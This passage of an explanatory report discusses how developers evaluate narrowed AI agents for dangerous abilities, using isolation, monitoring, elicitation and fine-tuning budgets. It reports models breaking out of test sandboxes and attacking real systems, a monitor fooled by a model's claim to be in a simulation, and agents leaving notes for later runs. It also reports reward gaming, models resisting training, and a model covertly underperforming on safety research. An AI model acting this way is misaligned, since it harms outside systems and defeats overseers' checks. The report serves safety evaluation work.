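Some searches produce a model more dangerous than the one the evaluators began with. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 practice environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. They wanted to test whether learning to cheat would make the model behave worse elsewhere, and it did. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and, to satisfy a scoring program, gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much.

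The result is useful to anyone who designs training, but Anthropic had to create a harmful model to get it. The weights of such a model need protection from theft for as long as they exist. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and stopped its researchers from using it.

A model without safeguards can also reach far more people than its developers intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where the bioweapon filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had intended the setting that disabled the filters for internal use only, and the setting also disabled logging. These people weren't searching for dangerous abilities, but evaluators rely on similar exceptions,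 and an exception that also disables logging makes later misuse hard to find.

The records of a successful search can be dangerous too. A red team's archive of varied, effective prompts is a collection of working attacks, and examples that teach one model a dangerous task for a test could teach it to another. But outsiders can't check a company's conclusions if it keeps the records secret. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that because the company had withheld the logs, nobody outside it could evaluate its claim that the usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript. It also agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to other transcripts and to its staff, which allows some checking without making everything public.

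### Lessons that outlast the search

Exploration during training changes a model's weights, so a harmful shortcut that earned a reward can reappear in quite different situations. Tests normally leave the weights unchanged, so trying something harmful in one run doesn't make a model more likely to try it in the next.

OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model behind the Hugging Face incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks the training may have made the model more inclined to do similar things in the hacking tests. Agents also shared information without permission more often as the run went on.

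Developers can undo such lessons if they notice them early. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. It had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the habit appeared and changed the training environments. In April, it froze changes to those environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating. If developers notice a habit only after training, they may have to train against it, which can leave it suppressed rather than removed.

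Agents can also pass on lessons without any change to their weights. When OpenAI rebuilt the software service in early July, it unknowingly erased the message board that agents had made there. By 8 July, agents had built another. So evaluators who start every run with a fresh copy of the model also need to clear any shared system where an earlier copy could have left notes.

### Exploring widely in isolation

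The main way to keep the benefits of a wide search is to let an agent explore where it can't hurt anyone, then deploy a narrower one. A robot can swing a simulated knife at a simulated person thousands of times, much as the safety critics described earlier learn from simulated failures. A language model can attack an imitation network on a sealed computer with its filters off, while customers get a version with filters, restrictive instructions and monitors.

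Some evidence suggests that the narrow half of this arrangement works. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But these safeguards restrict what the agent does without changing its weights, so they protect only people who deal with the agent through the company's own products. Someone who ran the weights separately would have the same agent that evaluators tested.

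A weakness of simulation is that it differs from the real world. A real knife may slip in a robot's hand in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce, and a real network may contain systems that nobody thought to imitate. A language model's reasoning about whether it is in a simulation can also change its behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

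The newer models may be safer in the real world than the 30% suggests, because a model that would never attack a real company might attack one in a simulation it correctly recognised. But Mythos 5 also called its environment simulated while it was attacking real systems, so a model's claim to be in a simulation is not much reassurance. The newer models may make the same mistake in the real world.

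Isolation can also fail, even after careful checks. OpenAI had tested its environment, but the agents got out through unknown flaws. At Anthropic, isolation failed because of a misunderstanding with the company that had built the tests. Anthropic concluded that it had relied mostly on one layer of protection when it needed several. It now asks outside evaluators to keep hacking tests off the internet by default and to check the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second isolated environment around the first.

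Evaluators should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. The instruction still applies if the isolation fails. Falsely believing that there is no internet would give the model a reason to treat real systems as imitations.

Monitoring is another safeguard. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but no such monitors were running on those tests. But a monitor can make the same mistake as the agent it watches. One of the newer monitors that Anthropic tried would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

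### When a search is worth the risk

Since isolation sometimes fails, evaluators have to decide whether what they might find justifies the danger. An example with invented numbers shows how the decision works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. If it does and the evaluators miss it, there is a 5% chance that someone will misuse it and cause harm of 100, in arbitrary units. A test detects the ability 80% of the time, and the developers then prevent the misuse. The test prevents an expected harm of

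0.10 × 0.05 × 100 × 0.80 = 0.4

If a containment failure costs 50, testing is worthwhile as long as fewer than 0.4/50, or 0.8%, of evaluations end in one.

Suppose that developers leave a subject out of training, and that this cuts the chance that the model has the ability from 10% to 2%. If nothing else changes, the test is worth 0.08 and is justified only if containment fails in at most 0.16% of evaluations. Successfully narrowing what the model learns therefore makes a risky search harder to justify. But the developers need a reason to believe the 2% figure beyond having left the subject out. Otherwise they may skip the test that would have shown they were wrong, and the hacking results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that this could easily happen.

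The 0.8% limit applies to a whole evaluation, which can consist of many runs. With 1,000 independent runs, each run's chance of failure must stay below about 1 in 125,000. Anthropic's July search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The comparison is rough because four of the six shared one misconfigured test and one target, so the failures were not independent. The costs in the example are invented, so the example can't show whether Anthropic's tests were worth running.

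The same arithmetic helps in choosing how to test. Suppose an agent without internet access would reveal the ability only 60% of the time, instead of 80%. The isolated test is then worth 0.3, so internet access adds 0.1. Allowing access is justified only if it raises the chance of a containment failure by less than 0.2 percentage points. AISI now requires its evaluators to justify internet access each time and is building finer controls over what agents can reach.

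The calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the company that runs a test doesn't bear all of them. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents but had to deal with the break-in. Fines could shift more of the cost to the developer. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the EU's AI Act. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing.

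## How to evaluate an agent that was narrowed on purpose

Evaluators can justify a risky test more easily if they know which decision it will inform. For a narrowed agent, that decision depends mostly on how much effort it would take to elicit each dangerous ability. This might take one clever prompt, a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning or a year of research. Testing only the version that customers will use doesn't measure that effort.

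### Starting with the training record

Evaluators first need to know what the developer narrowed, how and at what stage, because refusal training, unlearning and omitted data call for different tests. One model can combine several kinds of narrowing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes three in gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered harmful text, especially about biosecurity, out of the pretraining data, cut several biology datasets to about half their size, and trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator who knew only about the refusals would try to get round them and might never ask what difference the missing text made.

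The record should also cover what happened before the restriction took effect. A robot trained with HaSD explores without restriction at first, so a record of only the final rule would omit the period when the robot was most likely to learn something dangerous.

Evaluators should next list the abilities that the agent would plausibly have learned in the excluded region. Watching the narrowed agent won't reveal them, so evaluators can consult people who know the subject or let an unrestricted agent explore the same region in a simulator. For each ability, they should check whether the narrowed agent practises the same steps in some permitted activity. For example, handing over a spoon is close to handing over a knife, and repairing faulty code is close to finding flaws to attack. Abilities like these belong at the top of the list because the agent may already have them.

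### Choosing which versions to test

A developer usually has several versions of an agent, and each answers a different question:

| Version | What testing it shows |
|---|---|
| As released | What an ordinary customer can get |
| Filters and monitors off | What someone can get by slipping past them |
| Helpful-only | What the agent can do when it doesn't refuse |
| Checkpoint from before the narrowing | What the agent could do before later training suppressed or removed it |
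| Sibling trained without the restriction | What the excluded region would have taught |

Testing the released model can give a very different result from testing a retrained version. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The zero score is useful for judging the refusals, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

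If a developer left a subject out from the start, no earlier checkpoint will have the ability, so only a sibling can show what the omission achieved. Training a sibling is expensive, but Moonshot did so to measure the effect of its cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Wallace and colleagues used a cheaper substitute when they studied gpt-oss, whose biology datasets had been halved. They compared it with o4-mini, an existing OpenAI model with similar general scores and no such cut. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and the two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the datasets had apparently made little difference. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways. It is also little help in judging the filter for harmful text, which OpenAI reused from an earlier model and may have applied to o4-mini too.

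Anthropic tested different versions of Claude Opus 5 for different subjects. For the automated biology tests, it ran several snapshots from different points in training and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be a slight overestimate, which is the safer error. For the hacking tests, Anthropic used the final model with the external safeguards off, which removes the filters but leaves any reluctance the model learned in training.

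Evaluators can reasonably skip the helpful-only version if they count refusals and find almost none. Wallace and colleagues did this with o3, another OpenAI model, which refused 0.7% of the time in their hacking tests.

### Getting the most out of each version

Evaluators then try to raise the scores with better prompts, better tools and more attempts, as a determined user would. On ExploitBench, Anthropic used the test's own software rather than a custom *scaffold*, the program around a model that manages its tools and memory. It raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that the model would reach its turn limit before the time limit. In one set of runs, the software also prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a complete exploit. The model reached an average of 10.14 out of 16 checkpoints in those runs and 9.62 in the others.

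The gain is only 5%, and some of it may be chance. But telling a model to keep trying is a very small change, so if it helps at all, the score without that instruction was probably below the model's limit. A scaffold designed for building exploits might have raised the score further.

Evaluators can't try every possible improvement to an agent. METR (2024) suggests starting with basic elicitation, looking at how the agent still fails, and separating the failures that a little more work would probably fix from the rest. If a coding agent fails because it misunderstands a tool's time limit, a user could fix that in an afternoon, so evaluators shouldn't treat the failure as a lack of ability. If the agent can't follow how the program works, better prompts are less likely to help.

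Anthropic gave its models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project meant to produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic treats this as one reason to consider Opus 5 less able than Mythos 5 to replace the rare experts who could develop a new biological weapon.

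By METR's approach, the failure might count as fixable. Someone could tell the model to stop checking after an hour, or give the checking to a second agent. The card describes no attempt at either. The runs are reasonable evidence that Opus 5 does worse than Mythos 5 with the same instructions, but weak evidence of what it could do with better ones.

Extra effort doesn't always improve a model much. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss at hacking competitions, including training it on a stronger model's solutions and letting it choose the best of several next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk detection on a live system.

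Even so, METR would call many of the remaining failures fixable. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate ones have helped in other research.

### Training up to an attacker's budget

To find out what an agent could still learn, evaluators have to train a copy of it, up to a limit they set in advance. A sensible limit is the amount of training a realistic attacker could carry out.

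Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. The attacker had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. The researchers played this attacker using OpenAI's own training methods. One stage of training reduced refusals to almost zero. They then trained one copy on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They kept the hardest challenges for the final test and blocked websites where the model could have looked up the answers.

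The biology copy improved substantially, mostly because it had a browser and no longer refused. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. The hacking copy hardly improved and solved none of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither copy had reached "High", the level at which the company requires strong safeguards before release.

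Wallace and colleagues' test is much more demanding than checking whether the released model refuses. But when a developer has filtered a model's pretraining data, an obvious further test is to train the model on the removed documents, and they didn't do that. They accept that it might have improved the model further, although they take the comparison with o4-mini as a sign that an attacker would find no quick gains there. Their training dataset was also small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

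In an outside review, METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had carried out the fine-tuning, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Evaluators should give a control, such as an unrestricted sibling, the same training as the narrowed agent and compare the costs. If the narrowed agent reaches a dangerous score for $20,000 and the sibling reaches it for $18,000, the narrowing has added only $2,000 to the attacker's costs.

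The biology and cyber chapters of the Opus 5 card describe no fine-tuning to draw out abilities, so they don't show how quickly the model would improve at building exploits if someone trained it on the tasks Anthropic left out. Anthropic limited its biology testing to automated tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, and did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons.

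The company had a reason to test less. It judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, and it had already decided to apply strong protections against biological misuse and hacking filters much like those on Claude Fable 5. More testing might not have changed those decisions. But the results of the testing it did couldn't justify releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model on hacking tasks.

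### Open weights and agents that keep learning

An agent released with open weights needs a harder test because the developer can't take the weights back and attackers can make unlimited attempts in private. Attacks may also take less effort after release as people find better training methods and build better tools. A test based on today's attackers may be too easy within a year, so its budget should include a generous margin.

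An agent that keeps learning after release may acquire a dangerous ability without an attacker, so evaluators should instead base its training budget on the experience it will gather before the next test. Suppose the kitchen robot learns from 40 tasks a day and its developer plans to retest it every 90 days. It will learn from 3,600 tasks between tests, so the evaluators should let a simulated copy learn from at least that many. If the copy acquires a dangerous skill after 2,000 tasks, the real robot could do so in 50 days, and the planned interval is too long.

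The time is far shorter if robots share what they learn. A thousand of them would get through 2,000 tasks in a little over an hour. No retesting schedule could keep up, so the developer would have to test each shared update before sending it out.

### What official texts ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may choose another way, but the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026.

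The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's requirements for elicitation. Developers who sign must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model. The methods must also match what likely misusers could do and how people will use the model. Examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, scaffolds and more computing time.

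OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI will release the weights, it also calls for fine-tuning. The framework treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

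METR's guidelines are more practical. Besides sorting failures by how easy they are to fix, METR asks evaluators to finish with a report in which they summarise the results, address any warning signs and vouch for the test as a whole. METR has also published an example of a complete protocol for risks from autonomous systems, and considers its advice on elicitation useful for any evaluation that depends on what a model can do.

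The UK AI Security Institute's notes on Opus 5, which Anthropic reproduces in full, contain the kind of detail that makes a result usable. The institute allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated networks and warned that a higher limit would probably improve the model's performance. It also explained how its networks differ from real ones.

Most of this guidance concerns the attacker's skill and the evaluator's effort. It leaves developers largely free to decide whether to restore data or tasks they left out. OpenAI's framework, for example, ties fine-tuning tests to the access people will have, so a model that customers can only use through the company's website might never be tested that way. This is reasonable as long as the weights stay secret and customers can't fine-tune the model, but the developer should state both conditions next to the result.

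### Agents that hold back

An agent can also narrow itself. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to resist reinforcement learning that would have brought out particular abilities. The models often succeeded, though a different kind of fine-tuning quickly reversed this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model could underperform in tests without being detected when instructed to. OpenAI later reported, in November 2026, that the model had covertly done worse work on some safety research.

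Evaluators should try more than one kind of training before they conclude that an ability takes a lot of training to reach. If they suspect that an agent is deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's framework calls for a method that overcomes this or, failing that, a cautious estimate of the most the agent could do.

### Reporting the cost and testing again

For each ability on the list, evaluators should report the easiest route they found to a dangerous level, including the version they started from, the tools, the number of attempts, the training data, the money and the expertise. Money alone can mislead, as Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more knowledge than a novice would have. If the evaluators never reached the dangerous level, they should report how much they spent trying, because "not reached after spending $50,000" is far more useful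 than "not capable".

The report should also list the changes that would make its results outdated. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when the old one no longer applies because of a change such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding a major feature. A narrowed agent also needs a new test when it gains a tool that could supply what its training left out, or when someone publishes a way to recover a suppressed ability with fewer resources.

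One default in OpenAI's framework works poorly for narrowed models. If a model is below the High level, versions that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning or compressing it ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in ability. But if the model is below that level only because it was narrowed, fine-tuning is itself a reason to expect such an increase.

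Developers can act before they have proof. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for hacking. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. By early September, OpenAI had used expert assessments and benchmarks, including a perfect score on ExploitBench, to conclude that Astra was at that level. If OpenAI had waited for the full assessment, it would have used Astra with weaker controls for several more weeks.

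### A robot with an adjustable restriction

Suppose a company trained the kitchen robot with α-HaSD, in which the input α sets how strongly people's preferences restrain the robot. It plans to sell the robot with α fixed at 1. According to the training record, about a fifth of the episodes ran with α at 0, so the weights probably contain unrestricted skills too. The evaluators' list includes bringing a blade to a person, throwing heavy objects and trapping someone against a counter, all of which they test in a simulator.

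To test the blade, the evaluators draw 2,000 random codes with α at 1, and the blade never touches the simulated person. With α at 0, it touches the person in 46 of 2,000 runs. The evaluators also train a controller to choose skills that bring the blade to the person, to find out the most the robot can do. After 500 practice attempts, the controller succeeds 90% of the time with α at 0 and 35% with α at 1. With the skills of a sibling robot that learned without any preferences, it succeeds 92% of the time.

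In this invented example, the robot at α = 0 is almost as dangerous as the unrestricted robot, so the preferences removed very little from its weights. Even with α fixed at 1, a controller can combine the restrained skills into an attack about a third of the time.

The company should not sell this robot. To remove the switch, it could train a new policy that copies only the behaviour at α = 1 and install that instead. The copy might still be vulnerable to the 35% attack, so the robot also needs a separate device that stops the arm whenever a person comes within half a metre of the blade. The learned policy must not be able to override this device.

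The evaluators would then repeat the controller test on the copy, fine-tune it to see how easily the other skills return, and try the device with a foam blade and a padded dummy. They would also need to finish testing the other abilities on their list, because a device that watches the blade won't prevent the robot from throwing a pan. The robot can go on sale if the device stops every attack and the other tests find no comparable danger. A later update that let the robot learn in customers' homes would require a new evaluation.

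### A coding agent trained without security tasks

Now suppose a company has left security tasks out of a coding agent's reinforcement learning, but not out of its pretraining text. Before testing, the company decides that completing exploits for 50% of a private set of flaws would be dangerous. It runs every test on a sealed network and gets these invented results:

| Version | Extra effort | Exploits completed |
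|---|---|---|
| As released | None | 2% |
| Filters off | None | 24% |
| Helpful-only | None | 26% |
| Helpful-only | Better tools, 30 attempts | 41% |
| Helpful-only | Better tools, 30 attempts, $20,000 of training | 57% |
| Helpful-only sibling trained on security tasks | Better tools, 30 attempts | 63% |

The filters provide most of the protection in the released product, and the agent's own refusals add very little. Leaving out the security tasks lowered the score from 63% to 41%, but $20,000 of training restored 16 of the 22 lost points.

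The company can release the agent through its own website with the filters on. With the methods tried so far, a customer who got past the filters could reach 41%, which is nine points below the dangerous level. Because that figure is a lower bound and close to the dangerous level, the company should use filters as strong as those it would put on an agent above that level, and test again when better tools appear.

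The developer should not offer fine-tuning yet. It could reject training data about security, but ordinary programming exercises might also improve the agent's exploits, and the evaluators haven't measured that. They should first fine-tune a copy of the agent on such exercises and test its exploits.

The company should also keep the weights private, since many criminal groups could find $20,000. It might object that another company's open-weight model already completes 60% of the exploits, so releasing a second one would add little risk. Wallace and colleagues relied heavily on this kind of comparison when they assessed gpt-oss. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could gradually raise what everyone can do to a dangerous level. In this example, the other model is already past the level the company chose in advance, and a second such model would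 give attackers another one to build on. If the company still wants to release weights, it could filter security text out of its next model's pretraining data and test whether reaching 50% then costs far more than $20,000.
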